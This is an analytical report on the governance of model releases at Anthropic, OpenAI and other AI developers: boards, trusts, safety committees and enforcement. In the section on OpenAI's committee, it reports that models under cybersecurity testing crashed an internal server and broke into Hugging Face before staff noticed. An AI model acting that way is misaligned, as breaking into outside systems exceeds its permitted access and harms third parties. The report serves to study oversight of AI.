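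Class N shares usually become Class A shares if Amazon, Google or another partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, but the buyer would only join the investors who share the 49.9%.

### How the board is chosen

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026) traced who had elected each director shortly before the listing. Ordinary shareholders had chosen Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with voting preferred shares had chosen Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. The trust's fourth seat was empty.

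Since the listing, the general vote has controlled the three seats that the Amodeis and Razavi held, and the founders can decide that vote on their own. The trust still has four seats, but it needs a further approval to fill one of them. Without that approval, it can be sure of only three of the seven seats, one short of a majority.

When the trust appointed Narasimhan in April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust made up a majority of the board. That majority ended in May, when Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the trust, resigned. The trust had not replaced him by early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

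For at least four months of 2026, Dario Amodei could therefore have won a board vote on a launch even if all three of the trust's directors had opposed him. Nothing suggests such a vote took place. The trust could have ended this by filling the seat, so either it did not consider the matter urgent or it had trouble finding someone suitable.

The trust's directors also do not have to follow the trustees' instructions, and they owe the same duties as the rest of the board. The trustees can remove a director who keeps approving launches they consider unsafe, but they cannot cast that director's vote.

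### Who the trustees are

The trust had filled four of its five trustee seats when Anthropic went public. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who advises the government on defense and technology, joined that October.

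According to Anthropic's announcement of Bernanke's appointment (Anthropic, 2026), trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its management and investors. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. A majority of the existing trustees chooses each new one, so with four in office, three must agree. Investors have no vote.

Management has some opportunity to influence the choice of trustees. The trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before appointing a new trustee, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company" under the exchange's rules. The exemption, which was written for companies with a dominant shareholder, therefore lets Amodei learn about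 new trustees before they take office.

A trustee can also leave to work for the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. But trustees who hope to work at Anthropic have a reason not to antagonize its leaders, even if they own no shares. A waiting period between the two roles would weaken that incentive.

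The trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain major actions, and loops gives as examples a transfer of a sufficiently capable model and a transfer of most of the company's shares. The trustees could then ask their directors to stop the transaction. Neither example covers an ordinary launch, in which Anthropic keeps the model on its own computers and sells access to it. The trustees would more likely hear about a launch from the directors they appointed or while advising management on major decisions about AI's risks.

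### How the trust can be changed or ended

In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and included a way to undo it. Most changes needed the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without it. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. This override protected investors if trustees behaved unreasonably, but investors could also use it to remove a trust that kept delaying model releases, if enough of them agreed.

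Outsiders could not tell exactly how large the supermajority had to be. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, quotes two sets of conditions. The first required approval from at least 85% of the general voting power, excluding the trust's own shares, so anyone with more than 15% of those votes could have blocked that route. The second required separate approvals, including from at least half of the Series A preferred shares, which went to early investors, and at least three-quarters of the other voting preferred shares. The analysis could not establish whether Anthropic's public description of the supermajority referred to these clauses or to the trust agreement, which was still secret.

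By September 2026, the charter no longer contained a way for shareholders to override the trustees. It allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed. The forum writer therefore concluded that any remaining way to bypass the trustees had to be in the trust agreement. Anthropic published the agreement with its prospectus on 26 October.

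After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but that the founders' 50.1% is not enough without the employees' support. The employees vote through their Class E shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described these in September as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues.

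This makes the trust safer from outside investors than it was in 2023. A fund manager who thinks Anthropic tests too much would now need support from the founders and employees to remove the trustees. But a long release delay could also reduce the value of their shares. Still, many employees chose to work at a company that says it puts safety first, so they might refuse to weaken the trust even if their shares would gain.

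Employees could be a check on the founders if they heard both sides before voting. That check would be weaker if the founders called a vote during a dispute, when staff might feel they had to choose between the trustees and the people who built the company. OpenAI's staff faced a similar choice in November 2023 after its board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all of its 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Fortune (2026) recounts, and the board gave way.

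Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share ending up with someone not bound by the company's mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This adds little, because the balancing requirement would apply to them anyway.

### Who can enforce the trust agreement

The voting trustees, the company, the holder of the Class F share and some large shareholders can enforce the trust agreement. To qualify, a shareholder or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year and must keep at least 10% throughout the lawsuit. Sharma explains that the calculation leaves out the Class F share and any shares that trustees own.

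Excluding non-voting shares, ten percent of the remaining votes was worth roughly $100 billion at the offer price, about 50,000 times the $2 million in shares needed to sue over the balancing requirement. Investors who first bought shares in the public offering cannot qualify before November 2027, even if they join together.

The high threshold helps safety testing because a hedge fund with a small stake cannot use lawsuits to wear down trustees who support a delay. But if the trustees neglected their work by leaving a board seat empty for years, they would be unlikely to sue themselves, and the founders and management might be content with a weaker trust. Only a very large group of outside shareholders could then take the matter to court.

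A better arrangement might let a safety organization or a public official enforce the agreement. Since a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to complain, Anthropic could have chosen almost anyone as the enforcer. Shareholders with less than 10% can still use their ordinary legal remedies against the company and its directors.

### How Anthropic approves a release

Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities, studies how the model could help someone carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to hold back or restrict the model. The board's safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell in October 2026, helps oversee the process.

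Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company prepares a Risk Report that assesses the dangers and the plans for dealing with them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, both company positions, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. In most cases, the policy does not require the board or the trust to approve the report.

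The board and the trustees must both explicitly approve a release when the case for it relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' models already pose. Suppose tests show that a new model could help a moderately skilled criminal break into company networks. If Anthropic argued that its filters would stop nearly all such attempts, the two officers could approve the release. If it argued instead that the filters are imperfect but that criminals can already get the same help from a competitor's model, the decision would have to go to the board and the trustees.

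This is a sensible place to require outside approval. The argument about competitors is often true, but any developer in a race can use it, and if they all do, each can justify releasing a model it wouldn't have released without the race. Investors worried about losing customers to a rival would also favor the argument. The trustees don't profit from the launch, so they can judge it without that pressure.

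The approval process is weakest at the step before approval, when someone has to decide whether a report relies "heavily" on the comparison with other models. The people who write and judge the report are best placed to decide this, and they could avoid the requirement by mentioning competitors briefly and resting most of the case on Anthropic's own safeguards. Sharma asks who ensures that the company obtains the required approvals before it proceeds, and how it would settle a disagreement among management, the board and the trust.

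The policy is also easier to change than the trust agreement. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development under certain conditions. A later revision could narrow the trustees' role in Risk Reports without affecting their right to elect directors.

### Stopping a launch that the chief executive wants

Suppose Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wants to release a model next week, but the head of the testing team wants another month and the Responsible Scaling Officer agrees with the testing team. The policy gives the final decision to both Amodei and the officer, so the officer's refusal should at least delay the launch. But the officer would be resisting the chief executive, and might need the board's support to keep refusing.

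The board has the clearest power to stop the launch. It can order Amodei to wait and can replace him if he does not. With all seven seats filled, the trust's four directors could impose a delay even if the other three objected. But if one of the four thought the safeguards were good enough, the launch would go ahead by four votes to three.

The directors would also have to know about the disagreement in time. Two of them, both chosen by the trust, regularly see the evidence through the safety and risk committee. A testing team that could go directly to this committee would have a much better chance of being heard than one whose concerns reached the board only through the chief executive.

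The trustees can block the launch directly only when the Risk Report needs their approval. Otherwise, the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They could urge their directors to act and, if the directors refused, replace them and wait for the new board to meet. They would need the further approval for one of the four seats, and candidates willing to join a board during a dispute.

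A week is very little time for the trustees to replace directors and for the new board to act. The trustees' power to replace directors is therefore more useful for changing how Anthropic makes future release decisions than for stopping one launch. The new board could also restrict the model after its release, but some of the harm might already have happened.

Outside investors have no formal way to stop or speed up the launch. They can still put financial pressure on the company or try to persuade the founders, but they cannot replace the board.

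### Is the trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early criticism, argued that Anthropic had not shown the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. Shareholders could apparently overrule the trust under secret terms. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed.

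Anthropic has since answered much of this criticism. It published the trust agreement four days after that report. The trust has used its right to choose directors, and ordinary shareholders can no longer expect to overrule it without the founders' support. A PBC whose investors elect the whole board has no comparable protection. The trust now looks more vulnerable to the founders, who control three seats, run the company and could overrule the trustees with the employees' help.

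The founders also know far more about the models than the trustees do. Trustees have other jobs and depend on the company for much of their information. A trustee who suspected that testing had been too short would have to question the technical staff who built the system, and might have only days to do it. Access to outside experts would help, particularly if the trustees could choose them.

Critics also doubt that the trustees know enough about AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trust once had more AI safety experience. Paul Christiano, an early trustee, left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Jason Matheny had left four months earlier to avoid conflicts with policy work at the RAND Corporation, a research organization. The trustees in office at the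 listing came from global health, national security, economics and astrophysics.

This may not matter much for choosing directors. The trustees need to recognize people who will ask hard questions and resist pressure, and a former central banker has useful experience of making unpopular decisions. Stubbs has spent decades judging whether evidence supports a surprising claim. To approve a Risk Report, however, the trustees must judge whether a model adds little to the danger that others already pose, which depends on technical details such as how much a competitor's model helps an attacker. Their approval would mean more if at least one trustee had years of experience testing AI models, and the trust still had a vacancy when Anthropic went public.

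The trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Claude Mythos, a model that the company at first made available only to selected organizations. This is the best sign that the trustees influence releases. If the report is correct, they took part, before the model was widely available, in a decision that reduced Anthropic's sales at least in the short run. Their advice may have strengthened the position of staff who wanted more caution.

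But encouraging a company to be careful is much easier when its leaders already lean that way, and no public evidence shows that management wanted to release Mythos widely until the trustees objected. There is also no publicly known case of the trust or its directors stopping a launch that Dario Amodei wanted. The trustees may be too weak to do so, or management may avoid proposing launches that the trustees would oppose.

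## OpenAI's foundation and its agreement with the attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI's commercial company, and one of the foundation's committees can halt the release of a model. The company's directors must also ignore shareholders' returns when deciding safety and security questions, which goes well beyond what Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation. OpenAI accepted these terms in 2025 to settle the concerns of two state attorneys general, who can go to court if it breaks them. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and outsiders know little about how the committee uses its power.

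### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no shareholders, so no investor could press it to launch a product. It relied on donors, including Elon Musk, who gave $38 million in the early years, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Training large models costs far more than that. Altman later testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

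In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and capped what its investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The caps would have mattered a great deal if AI had transformed the economy, but they did little to reduce the pressure to launch early, because an investor far below the limit still gained from every extra dollar of profit.

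On paper, OpenAI's earlier structure protected its mission more fully than its current one does. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors had no vote on who sat on that board. Not For Private Gain explains that the subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission above everything else. Microsoft, the largest investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology, except for artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the nonprofit could have decided never to sell AGI.

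### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed. According to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) recounts that investors also put heavy pressure on the board and that Altman returned after four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

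The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, as they threatened, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no employees, and Microsoft could have continued the same work without nonprofit control. Many employees also held equity that would have lost most of its value. The staff's threat put enough pressure on the directors that investors did not need votes.

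People still disagree about whether safety caused Altman's dismissal. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, while Fried and Reiter say safety was apparently part of the reason. The two explanations may overlap. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that Musk's lawyer later alleged that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. If that was true, the directors' loss of trust was also a safety problem, because a board depends on its chief executive to report which tests the company has run.

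Fried and Reiter call people who can override investors for the sake of a company's mission "mission guardians." They argue that OpenAI's guardians achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, the directors who worried most about safety lost their seats, and leading researchers, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, eventually left to start competing companies. On this view, guardians can do harm by acting too forcefully as well as by doing too little.

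The events of 2023 show that directors who want to overrule management need the support of the staff, or at least their patience. A board might still be able to stop a launch, because delaying a model is much less drastic than dismissing a popular chief executive without a detailed explanation, and few employees would resign over another month of testing.

### How the attorneys general changed the restructuring

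In March 2025, the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI. The round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure into a new legal form by the end of the year.

Under the first plan OpenAI announced, in December 2024, a PBC would run the business and the nonprofit would become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October 2024, and she worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. After pressure from both, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter sent to Bonta that month, defended the revised plan and accused its critics of "serious misconceptions".

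The table, based on a comparison by Not For Private Gain, shows what changed between the old structure, the first plan and the outcome.

| | 2019 to 2025 | First plan, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Does the nonprofit control the company? | Yes, including management | No | It appoints the directors and can block unsafe releases |
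| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Are investors' profits capped? | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus profits above the caps | Reportedly between 9% and 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

Investors got rid of the caps on their returns, and the nonprofit gave up general control of the business but kept its authority over safety. SoftBank's deadline probably also helped the attorneys general, because a lawsuit from either of them could have delayed the restructuring past it.

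Microsoft also gained a larger interest in OpenAI's growth. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services as part of the restructuring.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General on 27 October 2025, and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced similar commitments the next day. The California memorandum gives the nonprofit the "sole power" to appoint the PBC's directors as long as it holds a special class of shares. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up those shares.

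The foundation can also remove directors, but it shares this power with the other shareholders. Shareholders can dismiss a director with two-thirds of their votes, but they can dismiss no more than one-third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carried equal votes, investors would have needed Microsoft's support to dismiss a director against the foundation's wishes when OpenAI restructured, because shareholders other than Microsoft and the foundation held only 47%. Investors could therefore remove directors who kept delaying models, but the foundation would choose their replacements.

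The condition that matters most for testing is that the PBC's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". In the earlier example of a 30-day delay, OpenAI's board would therefore have to disregard shareholders' net loss of $300 million, which an ordinary PBC's board had to weigh against the benefit to everyone else.

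Even so, the rule does not oblige the board to wait. A director could believe that people would benefit from having the model a month sooner. Directors could also consider revenue indirectly, if they think losing it would damage the mission by leaving OpenAI too weak to compete with less careful developers. They would have to believe this sincerely, because a wish to please investors would not be a lawful reason.

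The agreement doesn't define "safety and security issues", and OpenAI hasn't explained how it interprets the phrase. The phrase clearly covers a decision to release a model with doubtful safeguards. But promising a customer a launch date, or cutting the testing staff's computing budget, could look like ordinary business even though it would affect how much testing gets done. The rule is also legally unusual because it exempts one kind of decision from part of the balancing requirement. No Delaware court appears to have ruled on whether a PBC's charter can do this.

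The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require extra precautions, "up to and including halting the release", even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC gives the committee an "effective approval right" over actions concerning safety and security. OpenAI had to send this contract to California but has not published it.

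The committee could only make recommendations when the board formed it in May 2024, and Altman was one of its members (OpenAI, 2024). He left that September, when the board gave the committee its authority over releases.

### Who can enforce the agreement

California can sue OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court for breaching the memorandum. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. Jennings can act in Delaware on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries. If the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, either attorney general could argue that its members had breached their duties to the nonprofit and the public. Neither needs the large shareholding required to sue over the balancing requirement.

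OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a weakening of the nonprofit's right to appoint directors. The state can hire experts to examine the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. The notice gives California time to seek a court order, but not the power to veto the proposal.

OpenAI does not have to give notice before a launch. Senior staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, but a company can test and release a model between meetings, so the officials would often learn about a rushed launch at the same time as the public. To win a case afterward, they would have to show that the directors acted for money, and the directors could say they expected the release to help people.

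The agreement also requires a public report on the mission every year, which Delaware law does not require. The first report was due around the end of October 2026, and OpenAI had not yet published it when Not For Private Gain reviewed the company's compliance that September.

### How OpenAI approves a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks whether a model could contribute to such harm through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or speeding up AI research beyond people's control. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

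Staff first run automated tests on the model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work or attacks on the model by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group recommends release, further testing or stronger protection. Under the framework, the group is to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

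The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. He also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decline to reappoint them. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so he can decide without waiting for it. Anthropic's policy requires a second officer to agree with the chief executive, so the two must at least discuss the decision.

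The Safety and Security Committee comes last under the framework. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions. OpenAI wrote the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, so it doesn't mention the committee's power to halt a release.

Suppose Altman wants to launch a model next week and the advisory group wants another month. He can overrule the group, and the committee, whose members must consider only the mission, can then overrule him if they know about the disagreement. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and receives all the information its directors get. This would not help much if Altman settled the matter without telling the board. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and a worried employee could take it to Kolter.

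The committee also relies on the staff who run the tests. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Only part of this process is enforceable under state law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code. OpenAI faces penalties if it violates that framework, but Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the Preparedness Framework, partly because it mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to outsiders.

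### What the committee is known to have done

The committee has used its power at least twice. In May 2026, Kolter testified that it had made two formal requests for delay and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that anyone at OpenAI outside management has held up a model. The lack of pushback is encouraging, although it could mean that the delays were short or that management already expected them. Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted. At least some of the delays may date from before the restructuring, in which case they are little evidence of how well the new agreement works.

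The committee's other requests for data suggest that it routinely looks at models before launch. It is not publicly known to have stopped any model for good.

The committee's part in the Hugging Face incident is much less clear. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that there was no need to stop it. The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. The models then broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realize they were responsible. The committee has authority over development as well as release, so it could have ordered a halt. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has since said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

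OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company later paused part of its newest models' training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The company had also found signs that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The announcement does not mention the committee, so management may have made these decisions alone.

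Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should stop developing a model at the Critical level until it has specified the safeguards the model needs. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released its first model at that level, Astra, on 3 September 2026, with stricter isolation during development and more monitoring. Not For Private Gain objects that the company had not yet updated the framework to set the standards those safeguards had to meet. The committee could have insisted on the update before the launch, but it is not publicly known whether the subject came up.

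### Doubts about the foundation's independence

When OpenAI restructured, all of the foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The same people therefore appoint the company's directors and serve as directors themselves. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Gioino (2026) reports in *Harvard Law* that, according to Fried, Altman selected the current board.

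Critics doubt that the foundation would use its power in a dispute. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony has since weakened that argument. But the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign in September 2026 that they had any staff of their own. The foundation had not appointed a chief executive either. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

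The foundation also has a financial reason to want growth. It will receive additional shares if the value of the PBC's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would take the company from about $500 billion to about $5 trillion if it issued no new shares. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee toward speed. The effect on any one launch is probably small, since a month's delay is less than 1% of the 15 years. It could matter more if the committee were considering slowing the whole company for years.

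OpenAI has partly answered the criticism about overlapping boards. Paul Christiano, the former trustee of Anthropic's trust, joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he, like Kolter, has no duty to the company's shareholders. His appointment also appears to meet the agreement's requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit. Both men are AI safety researchers, so the committee has more technical knowledge than Anthropic's trustees do.

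Kolter and Christiano may still be in the minority on the committee. Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman all belonged to it in 2024 and sit on both boards. If those three remain members, they could outvote Kolter and Christiano, although they too must ignore shareholders' interests when they act for the committee. The agreement requires directors with two roles to attend yearly training on keeping their duties separate, and the PBC's own chief compliance officer helps to teach it.

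### What the trial showed about commercial pressure

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's safety work comes from *Musk v. Altman*, in which Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable mission. After a three-week trial in Oakland, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI on 18 May 2026, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that she had told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." The verdict therefore does not establish that OpenAI tested its models well.

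Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, said the company had focused on research when she joined but became "more like a product-focused organization", according to NeuronFeed. She left after OpenAI disbanded her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI.

Campbell also testified that Microsoft offered GPT-4 to users in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's internal safety board had evaluated the model. She did not think the model was very dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to set "strong precedents" for later ones, TechCrunch reports in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The incident shows that a large investor that also sells a developer's models can release one before the developer has reviewed its safety, even without a seat on the board. A committee that approves OpenAI's own launches would also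 need authority over its partners' releases.

Other testimony was more favorable to OpenAI. Kolter said that about 200 people worked on safety there and that other teams had taken over some of the disbanded teams' research, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI, though she called this a "speculative opinion".

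None of this testimony shows an investor asking OpenAI to shorten a test. Campbell's account suggests a more gradual process, in which a company that depends on product sales comes to hire, reorganize and plan around its products. An agreement that governs individual safety decisions can do little to change that process.

### The planned share listing

Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not rush to list its shares, according to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September, it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest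 than it expected.

Fried told Gioino that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the company's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. No public evidence shows that the structure caused the weak demand in late 2026, and Anthropic's record sale shows that investors will buy shares in a company they do not control. OpenAI would also need California's consent to change the terms. But a state that values OpenAI's jobs and taxes might accept weaker terms, especially if the company said it needed the money to keep up with its rivals.

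A listing could also make the agreement easier to check. American securities rules require companies to publish their most important contracts when they sell shares to the public, and Anthropic published its trust agreement this way. OpenAI would probably have to release its full charter and might have to release the contract that gives the committee its approval right. Investors and the public could then see which decisions need the committee's consent.

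## How other forms of control compare

Anthropic and OpenAI both give some power over releases to people whom investors did not choose. At Google, Meta and SpaceX, a parent company or a founder makes the final decision. The comparison below covers who can delay a release, who can remove that person, whose money is at stake and what outsiders can see. The law scholars Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians like Anthropic's and OpenAI's can do more harm than good. New state laws apply to large developers whatever their legal form.

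### A laboratory inside a large company

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and has no investors of its own. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, can hold back a model, but Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule or replace him. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, and in 2025 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held slightly more than half of the votes that elect it.

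Alphabet can more easily afford to delay a model than Anthropic can. Its revenue has exceeded $100 billion a quarter since late 2025, so a delay costing $550 million, as in the earlier example, would take about half a percent of a quarter's revenue, compared with 3% at Anthropic. Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, which a late model would hardly affect at first. But Google fears losing search users to other companies' chatbots, so its managers may have reasons to hurry beyond Gemini's own sales.

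Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that DeepMind's senior managers had been negotiating for greater independence. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021, leaving an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives to review DeepMind's work.

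DeepMind's managers had little to bargain with, because Google already owned the laboratory and paid for its research. OpenAI's nonprofit kept its authority in 2025 partly because two attorneys general could have gone to court, and no public official had similar power over Google. Anthropic announced its trust while it was still a young company raising money, when investors who disliked the terms could decline to invest. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and the combined group now builds the models used in Google's products, so separating it from Google would be much harder today.

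Google publishes a safety framework and reports on its models, but Alphabet's quarterly accounts do not show how much it spends on safety testing. Outsiders would also struggle to learn of a dispute over a launch, since everyone involved works for the same company.

### Founders who control the votes

Meta is a conventional corporation controlled by Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive and chairman. Most of his shares carry ten votes each, so in 2025 he had about 61% of the votes while owning about 13% of the company. If Zuckerberg delayed a model for three months, other shareholders could complain or sell their shares, but they could not vote him out. They also could not stop him from releasing a model too early.

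Founder control can therefore protect testing from impatient investors about as well as a trust can, if the founder wants that. In the 30-day example, shareholders lose a net $300 million by waiting. An owner of 13% would bear $39 million of that, which a founder worth over $100 billion can easily ignore. But he can just as easily ignore his own testing staff. Anthropic's founders also hold a majority of the general votes, but they have to work with a board on which the trust can fill four of the seven seats, while nobody at Meta has power comparable to the trust's.

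Elon Musk's xAI, which dropped its benefit corporation status in 2024, became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. Musk controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes, so he has the final say on releases of the Grok models and other investors cannot remove him. Investors who bought into SpaceX for its rockets or satellite internet service now share the losses from any delay or disaster at xAI. SpaceX's other revenue could help xAI afford to delay releases. AI testing is now one of many subjects that SpaceX's board oversees.

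### Start-ups led by people who left OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both left OpenAI in 2024 and started their own companies. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman the year before and then regretted it. Both founders had good reason to think about mission guardians, but neither of their companies has any, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026).

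Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, tried to avoid commercial pressure by selling nothing. It announced in 2024 that it would work only on its first product, a safe superintelligence, or an AI far more capable than people. Investors had put in about $3 billion by April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. A company without customers loses no sales by running another test, so its investors have less reason to object to a delay. They will still want a return eventually, and the company has no public rule about what happens if they demand one before Sutskever thinks the system is safe.

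Murati's Thinking Machines Lab sells a service for customizing AI models. It raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. It is reportedly a PBC, and Murati's vote on the board reportedly outweighs those of all the other directors combined. If so, nobody can remove her without her agreement, and the decision to delay a release would be hers alone even in a PBC, much as it is Zuckerberg's at Meta.

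Outsiders know very little about either company. Neither has listed its shares, so neither has to publish accounts or its agreements with investors.

### Companies owned by foundations

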